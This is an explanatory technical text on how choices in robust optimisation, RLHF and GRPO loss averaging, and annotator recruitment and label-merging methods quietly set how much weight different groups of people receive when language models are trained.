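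Some developers set no group weights and instead require the groups' error rates or approval rates to be close. Hu and Chen prove that tightening such a requirement can leave both groups with fewer favourable decisions, so a smaller gap between groups is not evidence that the worse-off group gained.

### When losses are not comparable

The minimax rule compares losses across groups, so those losses must be on the same scale. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give a small example where noise makes this comparison misleading. The value to predict is always 0.1 in a steady group, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in a noisy group. The model can predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for everyone, and the loss is squared error.

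| Prediction | Loss, steady group | Loss, noisy group | Highest loss | Highest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The worst-group rule gives 0.6, which lowers the noisy group's loss by 0.03 and raises the steady group's by 0.21. But 0.25 of the noisy group's loss is unavoidable, since no prediction can anticipate a coin toss. Using excess loss, DoReMi's measure for sources, gives 0.3 when the baseline is the lowest loss available for each group.

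In simulations, *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) found that the group DRO solution moved towards the noisiest groups as differences in noise grew. Differences in information have a similar effect. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) notes that if two groups come from the same population but one has taken more tests, that group's best achievable loss is no higher than the other's. The group with fewer tests can therefore look neglected even when the model's predictions for it are as good as the data allow.

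With text, the tokenizer distorts the comparison too. Gamayun's tokenizer uses about twice as many tokens per word for Bulgarian as for English. If a model's loss per word is the same in both languages, its loss per token is about twice as high in English, so a worst-group rule applied to tokens would give English more weight. Loss per byte doesn't depend on the tokenizer, but Cyrillic letters take twice as many bytes as English ones in UTF-8. Comparing the total loss on translations of the same passages seems fairer, although translated text is often easier to predict than ordinary writing.

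Excess loss has its own problems. Agarwal and Zhang describe a choice between two models. The first has a loss of 0.5 for one group and 0.9 for another, while the second has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. Most people would choose the second. But if a third model could reach zero loss for the first group by failing the second group completely, the first group's excess loss equals its entire loss. The rule then picks the first model because its loss for that group is slightly lower.

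The developer also has to decide how much of a group's loss is noise. Suppose half of group B wants six sentences of warnings and half wants 14, so that B's average is still ten. B then has an average loss of 16 even at ten sentences, and minimizing the worst group's loss gives 5.8 sentences instead of 5. Subtracting the 16 from B's loss brings the result back to 5. That is right if the annotators were careless, but if they meant what they said, the developer has treated a real disagreement as error.

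### Group weights in preference training

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, brought the worst-group rule to RLHF. It divides annotators into groups, fits a reward model $r_g$ to each group's comparisons, and trains the language model $\pi$ on

$$\max_\pi \min_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The last term is a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point.

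*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the rule to direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the weights of groups with high cumulative losses, much as Sagawa and colleagues do. In tests on survey data from different countries, this improved results for the worst-off groups. However, the method also adds the group's name to the prompt, so the model can give A no warnings and B ten. The weights then determine how much training emphasises each group's preferences, and no group has to compromise. A chatbot that does not know its user's group still has to give every group the same answer.

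Rewards are even harder to compare than losses. Reward models learn only from differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for group A fits A's comparisons equally well but could change which group has the lowest reward. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) prove in *SharedRep-RLHF* that the lowest-reward group is the one whose preferences are spread most evenly over possible responses. This can hold only if the groups' scores share a zero point. When they do, MaxMin-RLHF favours the group with the weakest preferences, which may not be the group that a bad answer would hurt most.

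They also found that MaxMin-RLHF works poorly for small minorities, because it learns each group's preferences from that group's data alone. Their method uses everyone's comparisons to learn features that all groups share, and uses each group's own comparisons only to learn how that group combines those features. They tested it with simulated annotators and small language models. In a film-review task, the majority wanted short text and the minority wanted short, positive text. In a mathematics task, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority wanted brief ones and the minority wanted detailed reasoning. The table gives the minority's average score.

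| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True preferences known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

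Sharing features helped very small minorities but did slightly worse in mathematics once the minority supplied 15% of the data. Both methods performed well below what was possible with the true preferences. Even a rule that gives a minority absolute priority cannot serve it well if the developer has too little data to know what it wants.

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) addresses the scale problem by comparing each reward with past rewards from the same cluster of users, so a cluster that gives low scores to everything no longer looks neglected. It reports higher win rates than the standard method, with language models as judges. Like the method of Ramesh and colleagues, it aims to serve each kind of user separately. For a single shared model, the guaranteed minimum that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied can also apply to groups.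 Raising that minimum as far as possible gives the max-min rule, but a developer can choose a lower one. A guaranteed minimum is easier to explain to the people affected than an exponent.

### Who names the groups

All of these methods start from a list of groups, and the list affects the outcome. In the warnings example, the annotators and their wishes are the same in every row:

| Groups on the list | Ordinary average | Equal group weights | Worst group |
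|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2.6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| A, and B with C | 2.6 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| A split in two, B and C | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Under equal weights, a group gains influence by splitting. Under the worst-group rule, splitting makes no difference when the parts want the same thing, but merging B with C masks some of B's loss. People with extreme wishes also gain under this rule if they get a group of their own. If the half of B that wants 14 sentences becomes a separate group, the worst-group outcome rises to 7. Having more groups also means having less data about each, which brings back the problem that Mukherjee and colleagues found.

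Developers often group people by whatever categories they have, such as country, age or language, but these may not match how people disagree. Clustering annotators by their answers finds groups that do disagree, but someone has to choose the number of clusters, and the members of a cluster have no group name under which to object. *One Size, Many Fits* (2026), on generating advertising images, groups users differently for each product. That may suit advertising, where the aim is clicks, but an auditor would have no stable list of groups to check.

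Other methods need no group labels and protect whichever examples have high losses. Developers don't have to collect sensitive data such as religion or ethnicity, and these methods can protect a minority that nobody thought to list. But high losses also come from typing errors, careless labels and text that is hard to predict. Sagawa and colleagues warn that guarding against too wide a range of cases produces pessimistic models, optimized for implausible cases. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) reduces this risk by limiting how complicated the unknown groups can be, since a real group usually has a simpler description than a scattered set of errors.

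For conflicts between people, named groups seem the better basis for the training objective, because someone can then argue that a group is missing or has the wrong weight. A developer can still use a label-free method to find examples with high losses and have people read them. The developer can then fix any wrong labels and consider adding a group if some of the examples come from people who want something different.

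## Averaging over tokens, responses and prompts

Developers who weight groups on purpose write the weights down. The number the loss is divided by also sets weights, but these aren't named in the training code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, calls one such choice "a difference most people don't know they're choosing". In its example, two training runs differ only in the line of code that averages the loss, but one model drifts towards concise answers and the other learns to ramble.

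### Three denominators

Suppose a batch, the set of examples behind one update of the model, contains $N$ responses. Response $i$ has $T_i$ tokens, and $\ell_{i,t}$ is the loss on its $t$-th token. Three common averages are

$$\text{per token: } \frac{\sum_i \sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_i T_i} \qquad \text{per response: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t \ell_{i,t} \qquad \text{fixed length: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{C}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$$

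where $C$ is a constant, such as the longest response allowed. With one response of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, they give these weights:

| Average | Short response : long response | Token in the short one : token in the long one |
|---|---|---|
| Per token | 1 : 10 | 1 : 1 |
| Per response | 1 : 1 | 10 : 1 |
| Fixed length | 1 : 10 | 1 : 1 |

Per-token and fixed-length averaging give responses the same relative weights within a batch but not across batches. In a batch of two responses, per-token averaging gives a 100-token response half of the total weight if the other response also has 100 tokens, but an eleventh if the other has 1,000. Fixed-length averaging gives it the same weight in both batches.

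These weights are nominal because different tokens in a response can push the model's parameters in different directions. If the directions are unrelated, the total push grows with the square root of the response's length, so the ratio is closer to 1:3 than 1:10.

### When groups write at different lengths

Suppose groups A and B write the same number of sample answers for fine-tuning. A's answers are 100 tokens long and casual throughout, while B's are 1,000 tokens long and formal throughout. Per-token averaging gives B 91% of the weight on tone, while per-response averaging gives each group half.

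Suppose the groups also disagree about the answer itself, with A's responses all beginning with "yes" and B's with "no". Under per-token averaging, these first tokens have equal weight, so a model that fits the data outputs "yes" half the time. Under per-response averaging, A's first token has ten times the weight of B's, so the model outputs "yes" 91% of the time. Neither rule gives the groups equal influence on both tone and verdict, since per-response averaging favors the terse group on the verdict and per-token averaging favors the verbose group on tone.

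The tokenizer also affects how much weight each answer gets. With Gamayun's tokenizer, per-token averaging gives a Bulgarian answer about twice the weight of an English one with the same number of words.

### How GRPO handles length

Much of the recent argument about averaging concerns group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It works in these steps:

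1. The model writes several answers to one prompt, often 8 or 16. The "group" in the method's name is this set of answers, not a group of people.
2. A reward model or an automatic checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$.
3. The trainer subtracts the set's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which gives each answer an advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$.
4. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

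GRPO originally averaged the loss over the tokens in each response. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this affects right and wrong answers differently. A correct 100-token answer gets ten times as much encouragement per token as a correct 1,000-token answer, which favours brevity. But a wrong 1,000-token answer gets only a tenth as much discouragement per token as a wrong 100-token answer, so the model can learn to write longer answers when it is wrong.

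They also examined five open-source implementations of PPO, the method that GRPO adapts. All five divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that the division came from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and is affected equally. If so, engineers copied it into a setting where response lengths vary, and it became an aggregation rule that gives tokens in longer responses less weight.

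*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, switched from per-response to per-token averaging. Under per-response averaging, the model learned too little from good long answers because each of their tokens had so little weight. Training also barely penalised the gibberish and repetition that very long answers tended to contain, and answers kept getting longer. The switch raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, only from 41% to 42%, but it made training more stable and the growth in length healthier. A one-point gain in a sequence of changes is weak evidence of better accuracy, so the main argument for the switch is stability.

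*Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that per-token averaging has its own bias, because the balance between encouragement and discouragement depends on the lengths of the right and wrong answers. Suppose four of eight answers are right and have 100 tokens each, while the four wrong ones have 1,000 each. The advantages are +1 and −1, but discouragement gets ten times as much total weight as encouragement. Per-response averaging removes this imbalance but gives every answer the same weight, whatever its length.

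Liu and colleagues prefer a fixed length. In their test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers under GRPO kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Their version prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter. But it also dropped the division by the standard deviation, so the test does not isolate the effect of the length setting.

In mathematics, a developer can choose between these settings by measuring accuracy and cost. When users want different things, the choice also affects how much each user's wishes count. The model writes the answers in this stage, so per-token averaging gives more weight to people whose requests or preferences lead to long answers.

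### The weight in the standard deviation

Step 3 of GRPO contains another weight. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* derives it for people with different preferences, where each prompt comes from a user in a known preference group. Suppose an answer either satisfies the user, for a reward of 1, or does not, for a reward of 0, and the model's answers satisfy a given group with probability $\rho$. With many answers per prompt, the mean reward is $\rho$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$. The advantages are then

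$$A_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1-\rho}{\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = \frac{0-\rho}{\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

and their average size is

$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}} + (1-\rho)\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}} = 2\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$$

So each preference group has an implied weight of $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$, which is 0.5 for a group with a pass rate of 50% and 0.22 for one with a pass rate of 5%. The first group influences the model about 2.3 times as much as the second, even if both supply the same number of prompts. A group with a pass rate of 95% also has a weight of 0.22, but it has little left to gain. The worst-group rule would instead concentrate on the group at 5%.

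Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact result for any number of answers. If $k$ of $G$ answers pass, the size of the update is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

times the difference between the average directions in which the passing and failing answers push the model. If nobody divides by the standard deviation, the factor is $\sigma^2$. The table applies their formulas to the two groups, assuming that this difference is the same size for both.

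| Method | Pull at ρ = 0.5 | Pull at ρ = 0.05 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the standard deviation, many answers | 0.50 | 0.22 | 2.3 |
| Divide by the standard deviation, 8 answers | 0.46 | 0.12 | 3.9 |
| No division, many answers | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5.3 |

Removing the division therefore widens the gap. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' objection that the division gives very easy and very hard questions too much weight, because the two descriptions use different baselines. Without the division, training raises the average pass rate, a utilitarian rule with the prompt as the unit. With it, one percentage point of improvement at a pass rate of 5% counts 2.3 times as much as one at 50%. But the same change to the model moves a 5% pass rate about 5.3 times less than a 50% one, so the group at 5% still has less influence on training. *DisCO* (2025) derives the same two weights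 and argues for removing both, because a model should keep improving on questions it usually gets right or wrong.

The number of answers matters because a set of answers that all pass or all fail has no spread and produces no update. With eight answers, this happens for 66% of prompts in the 5% group and under 1% in the 50% group. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of prompts in a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems would produce no update at this setting. *DAPO* discards such prompts and samples others until the batch is full. If the two groups contribute equal numbers of prompts before filtering, the 5% group supplies only about a quarter of those that remain. The filter saves computing time but does not by itself change the ratio between the groups' pulls.

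### The personalised variant

In step 3, the personalised method uses the running mean and standard deviation of the preference group's past rewards instead. The researchers tested it on MovieLens, a film-rating dataset, by training an 8-billion-parameter model to pick which of four films a user watched next. They sorted users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation. Accuracy rose from 71.9% under GRPO to 75.7% under the personalised method, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters fell from 12.5 to 11.3 percentage points.

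The accuracy gain seems to depend on meaningful clusters, because it almost disappeared when the researchers assigned users to clusters at random. The evidence on fairness is weaker. The gap was 10.1 points with one cluster, larger with ten, 6.9 with twenty and 26.9 with fifty. A developer would need to test several groupings before counting on this method to narrow the gap.

The method also doesn't fully remove the weight it is meant to correct. If every prompt in a preference group has the same pass rate $\rho$, the running mean and standard deviation are again $\rho$ and $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$, so the advantages are the same as under GRPO with many answers and the ratio is still 2.3. With eight answers per prompt, the method lowers the ratio from 3.9 to 2.3, because a set of eight failures now produces an update.

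Dividing by the variance, $\rho(1-\rho)$, would equalise the two groups, since the average absolute advantage would be 2 at any pass rate. But a single success at a pass rate of 5% would then have an advantage of 20, so a few lucky answers could strongly affect training.

### What the normalisation is for

Engineers have good reasons to normalise rewards. Subtracting the mean reduces noise and replaces the separate model that PPO needs to predict rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the update independent of the reward scale. Without this division, a group whose rewards run from 0 to 10 would influence the update ten times as much as one whose rewards run from 0 to 1, only because of the difference in scale.

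However, the division discards information about how strong a preference is. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show that with two answers per prompt the advantages are always +1 and −1. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 therefore have the same effect as rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, because only which answer wins matters. They also show that GRPO combines the rewards with the starting model's preferences by a different formula from standard RLHF, and that without the division the reward part of the formula matches RLHF's.

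Subtracting the mean can also change the outcome when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its set. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to match the spread of human answers to opinion survey questions. The model gave two answers per prompt, and each answer's reward was higher if more people had chosen it and lower if it repeated the other answer. A repeat lowered both rewards by the same amount, so subtracting the mean cancelled the penalty and left only the reward for popularity. The model collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error against the human distribution rose from 0.20 to 0.49. When they kept the same reward but credited each answer with its effect on the whole set's reward, the model reproduced the minority's share and the error fell to 0.08.

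### What to read in the configuration file

The averaging rule usually appears as a short setting. *ARLArena* (2026), a framework for training AI agents, defines four names that an auditor may meet:

| Setting | Calculation | Equal weight for each |
|---|---|---|
| `token-mean` | Average over all tokens in the batch | Token |
| `seq-mean-token-mean` | Average within each response, then across responses | Response |
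| `seq-mean-token-sum` | Add up each response, then average across responses | Token |
| `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` | The same, divided by a length | Token, if that length stays constant |

The name does not settle everything, so an auditor should also check:

- **What the average covers.** Software often splits a batch into microbatches that fit in memory. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* gives an example with 10 tokens in one microbatch and 6 in the other, and divides both by 16. If the code divided each by its own count, tokens in the second would have 1.7 times the weight of those in the first. *DAPO*'s published formula divides by the tokens in all answers to one prompt, which gives each prompt equal weight, whereas `token-mean` pools the whole batch.
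- **Where the standard deviation comes from.** It may cover the answers to one prompt, the whole batch or a cluster's history. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a recipe for large training runs, averages the loss by prompt but normalises rewards across the batch. All prompts in a batch then share one divisor, so the ratio in the example is 5.3, as with no division.
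- **The number of answers per prompt and the filters.** The same recipe drops prompts whose answers all get the same reward, and permanently removes any prompt once its pass rate reaches 90%.

The weights depend on answer lengths and pass rates, so they can't be calculated from the configuration file alone. Suppose group A has a pass rate of 50% and gets 100-token answers, while group B has a pass rate of 5% and gets 1,000-token answers. With many answers per prompt and division by the standard deviation, A's nominal pull is 2.3 times B's under per-response averaging, but B's is 4.4 times A's under per-token averaging. An auditor therefore needs training logs that break down answer lengths and pass rates by group. The logs have to cover the whole run because pass rates change as the model learns.

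## Recruiting annotators and merging their labels

An averaging rule can only weigh the judgments that reach it. Before preference training starts, a developer has to find annotators, test them, hand out the work, throw away bad labels and decide what to do when people disagree about the same item. A group of annotators can gain or lose weight at each of these steps, and the effects multiply:

$$\text{weight of a group} = \text{recruits} \times \text{pass rate} \times \text{labels per person} \times \text{share of labels kept} \times \text{weight per label}$$

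Suppose two groups supply the same number of recruits, but people in the second are half as likely to pass the entry test and do half as much work if they pass. The second group then has a quarter of the first group's weight before anyone merges the labels.

### Recruitment

Early chatbots were trained with small pools of annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI labelled the data for InstructGPT. OpenAI kept the team small so that its researchers could stay in close contact with people who did the work full-time. It wanted annotators sensitive to the preferences of different groups, but could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Only 19 contractors answered a survey about their background.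 *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of what developers disclose about their training, reports that about 75% of these respondents were under 35 and about 90% had a university degree.

Academic projects have since recruited much more widely. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings of 21 language models by 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The researchers recruited only English speakers, through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They matched their UK and US samples to the census, and these samples give the two countries far more weight than their populations would. Prolific's workers outside those two countries live mostly in Europe and North America, so the researchers ran 33 separate country studies to give each world region a similar number of places in the rest of the sample.

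Kirk and colleagues then tested what would happen if a small group of participants chose one model for everybody. They drew groups at random, took the model that each group had rated highest, and looked at how other people had rated it. Groups of 10 picked a poorly rated model more often than groups of 100. Groups of 100 American men tended to choose worse models for the US population than representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white Americans chose slightly better models for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but worse models for non-white people. Even the most popular model was the first choice only 45% of the time when people compared it with up to three others. The groups chose between finished models, so the experiment does not show how much the choice of group would matter in training.

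### Screening by agreement

Developers usually test recruits before giving them work. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a common procedure in which developers measure how often each candidate agrees with other annotators and with experts, then keep only those who agree closely with the experts.

A screening test scored against the developer's labels can filter opinions as well as competence. Suppose 100 candidates take a test of 100 items, and each slips on 10% of the items. Sixty candidates share the developer's views, and the other 40 disagree with the developer about 30 items concerning religion. The first group matches the developer's labels on about 90 items. The second matches on about 66, which includes 63 of the 70 uncontested items and, through slips, 3 of the 30 contested ones. A cutoff of 75% removes nearly all of the second group, although they were just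 as careful as the first. The remaining annotators will agree with each other about religion, and the developer may take that as a sign of good data.

InstructGPT's records suggest that the effect can be weaker in practice. OpenAI's screening test had a soft cutoff of 75%, and the annotators who passed it agreed with each other 73% of the time. A separate group that had not taken the test agreed 77% of the time, so the test does not seem to have produced a more uniform pool. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the held-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy and the training groups' choices with 72.4%. It therefore mattered little which of these contractors supplied the labels. But they all came from the same vendors, so the result is weak evidence about people those vendors never reached.

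For Anthropic's 2022 assistant, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) instead spot-checked annotators' writing and did not test their labels. They guessed, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its answers. The annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. This method avoids selecting people directly for their opinions, but it gives more weight to fluent writers, who may want different things from a chatbot than other people do.

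Some developers also remove outliers after collecting the labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme in PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about harm, and compared this with random answers. Most people were more consistent than chance, but to very different degrees, and no separate cluster of bad annotators appeared. Without a clear gap between careful and careless annotators, any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and moving it changes whose labels count.

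### Labels per person

Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of their data, which gave those workers most of the influence without the researchers intending it. The researchers reviewed these workers' conversations and kept working with the ones they liked. Most of the data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers are paid per task. The researchers noted that these workers produce data much faster than people on Upwork, who can easily be paid by the hour. Paying per task gives more weight to people who work fast or have more free time.

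Suppose a pool of 100 people produces 10,000 labels, and 20 of them do 80% of the work. Each of the 20 supplies 400 labels and each of the other 80 supplies 25, so one prolific annotator counts as much as 16 of the less active ones. Now suppose that 5 of the 20 and 56 of the 80 prefer blunt answers to cautious ones. Those 61 people are a majority of the pool, but they supply only 5 × 400 + 56 × 25 = 3,400 labels, or 34% of the total.

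A formula that survey statisticians use for unequal weights shows how far such a pool shrinks. If person $j$ supplies $n_j$ labels, the pool is about as informative about the population's average opinion as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j n_j\big)^2}{\sum_j n_j^2}$$

people with equal weight. In the example, this is 31 people.

| Rule | Weight of the 20 most active | Weight of those who prefer blunt answers | Equivalent number of people |
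|---|---|---|---|
| Every label counts once | 80% | 34% | 31 |
| At most 100 labels per person | 50% | 48% | 64 |
| Every person counts once | 20% | 61% | 100 |

The last rule divides each label's weight by the number of labels its annotator supplied. This discards no data, but a careless label from someone who did 25 items counts as much as 16 labels from a prolific worker. A cap on labels per annotator is a compromise, but it discards labels the developer has already paid for. A developer can avoid the problem by setting quotas in advance, as PRISM did with six conversations per person.

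*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with annotators from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and compares it with PRISM and the data Anthropic released. The means in the table are calculated from the paper's totals.

| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons | Mean per person | Median per person |
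|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 | Unknown |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 | 19 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 | 67 |

In the two newer datasets, the mean is close to the median, which suggests that no small group did most of the work. If 20 of Anthropic's 115 annotators made 80% of the comparisons, those 20 averaged about 6,800 each and the other 95 about 360. An auditor who can get only two numbers about a pool should ask for the mean and the median.

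Smaller rules also affect how many labels a person contributes. Anthropic's interface let annotators mark how strongly they preferred a response. The researchers dropped comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, so an annotator who seldom felt strongly lost labels. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, producing 6 to 36 pairs. If every pair had counted once, a ranking of nine responses would have carried six times the weight of a ranking of four. OpenAI divided the loss by the number of pairs, so each ranking counted equally. It put all the pairs from a ranking into one training example to prevent overfitting and save computing time, and its paper does not mention fairness between annotators. OpenAI also took no more than 200 prompts from any one customer, which limited heavy users' influence over what the annotators judged.

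### One split item under six methods

Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one annotator each, to reduce costs. With one label there is nothing to merge, and disagreement between annotators can show up only if someone else labels a similar prompt. When several people label the same item, the developer has to choose how to merge their labels.

Suppose ten annotators rate how disrespectful a joke about a religious holiday is, on a scale from 1 to 5. Six give it 1 and four give it 5.

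| Method | What goes into the training data |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 |
| Full consensus | Nothing, because the developer drops the item |
| Average | 2.6, or 3 after rounding |
| One annotator at random | 1 with a probability of 60%, 5 with a probability of 40% |
| Keep every label | Six ratings of 1 and four of 5 |
| Weighting by estimated accuracy | 1, with near certainty |

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes majority vote as standard when developers train reward models on labels from several annotators. Majority vote satisfies the most people on a single item, but if the same six annotators disagree with the same four on 1,000 jokes, the six win every time. Picking one annotator at random for each joke would let the four decide about 400 of them. This costs no more than collecting one label per item, though each label is noisier than a majority vote.

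Requiring full consensus produces the cleanest labels but removes the items people disagree about. The model still has to respond to jokes about religion, so it relies on what it learned from pretraining and the uncontested items. Averaging uses everyone's rating, but here it yields a "3" that nobody gave. It also treats the distance from 1 to 2 as equal to the distance from 4 to 5, and people who exaggerate their ratings can shift the average.

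Keeping every label preserves the split between annotators, but it gives an item with ten labels ten times the weight of an item with one, unless the developer divides by the number of labels. The trained model may still not reflect the split. *Diverging Preferences* found that reward models scored contested pairs about as decisively as uncontested ones, even when trained on all the labels.

### How accuracy weighting treats dissenters

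The best-known accuracy-weighted method is Dawid–Skene, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1979. It estimates the true labels and the annotators' reliability together. In a simple version for yes-or-no questions, it works in these steps:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first guess at the true label.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy $q_j$ as the share of items on which they match the current guesses.
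3. Recalculate each label, giving annotator $j$'s vote the weight $\log\frac{q_j}{1-q_j}$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

An annotator with an estimated accuracy of 90% has a weight of 2.2, and one at 50% has a weight of 0. Annotators below 50% have negative weights, so a "yes" from one of them counts as evidence for "no". The full method estimates separate error rates for each true label, since someone may miss many offensive jokes but rarely flag a harmless one.

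The method infers accuracy from agreement because the true labels are unknown. Suppose the six annotators who found the joke harmless come from the first group in the screening example, and the four who objected come from the second. All ten are equally careful, and they split along group lines on 30% of the items. The method estimates accuracies of about 90% for the six and 66% for the four, because it counts most of the four annotators' votes on religion as errors. Their weights are 2.2 and 0.66. On the joke, the score is 6 × 2.2 = 13.2 against 4 × 0.66 = 2.7, which puts the odds that the joke is harmless at more than 30,000 to 1. With equal accuracies of 80%, the odds would have been 16 to 1.

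The lost weight also affects other items. Suppose two of the six join the four in objecting to a second joke. Six out of ten people find it disrespectful, but some of their labels count for less because they disagreed with a different majority earlier. The score is 7.0 for "disrespectful" and 8.8 for "harmless", so the method labels the joke harmless.

Giving less weight to people with low scores makes sense if the items have correct answers. On questions of taste or values, a low score may only mean that someone belongs to a minority.

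*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates such scores for two public preference datasets. In MultiPref, the mean was 0.646, and the scores below 0.4 belonged mainly to people who had labelled too few items for a stable estimate. Someone who does little work can therefore lose influence both by supplying few labels and by getting a low score. In HelpSteer2, scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. The weighting in step 3 would give the highest-scoring annotator a weight of 0.84 and the lowest a weight of −0.08. The paper attributes the spread to differences in quality and concludes that treating all annotators alike is suboptimal. Agreement scores alone cannot show whether that is right, because differences in opinion would produce the same pattern.

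### Ali and colleagues' experiment

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how merging annotators' labels affects a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person read five prompt-response pairs and rated every response for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias. This gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 pairs, with about three people per pair. People disagreed in 85% of cases.

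According to the extended version of the paper (2025), filters had already removed about a quarter of the recruits for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes or giving the same rating on all five questions. The last filter mostly catches people who aren't reading, but it could also remove someone who felt neutral about a bland response.

Ali and colleagues then merged the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change in score from before this training. The last column is calculated from the size of the dataset, and its bottom figure is an estimate based on the rate of disagreement.

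| Method | Change in toxicity | Labels available |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| One rating per pair | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Full consensus | −0.039 | About 260 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 1.5 times as much as taking the majority vote and six times as much as requiring full consensus. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

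The results support the first claim better than the second. Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every label, with a third as many labels, so the number of labels doesn't fully explain the advantage over majority vote. But majority vote hardly differed from using one person's rating. With three raters and five possible answers, often no two raters agree, and majority vote then picks one of their answers at random. Larger panels might give a different result. Full consensus did poorly, but this may largely be because it had only about a twentieth of the data. The experiment did not include a random sample of the same size for comparison.

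Lower toxicity also doesn't show fair representation. A model trained only on labels from the most easily offended raters might have been even less toxic while ignoring everyone else's views. Finding out whether minorities gained would require asking them to rate the trained models.

Using a coarser rating scale had a similar effect to merging. Converting the five-point ratings to three points reduced the improvement from 0.242 to 0.225, and converting them to "agree" or "disagree" reduced it to 0.198. The two-way version dropped every neutral rating, so it left out undecided people.

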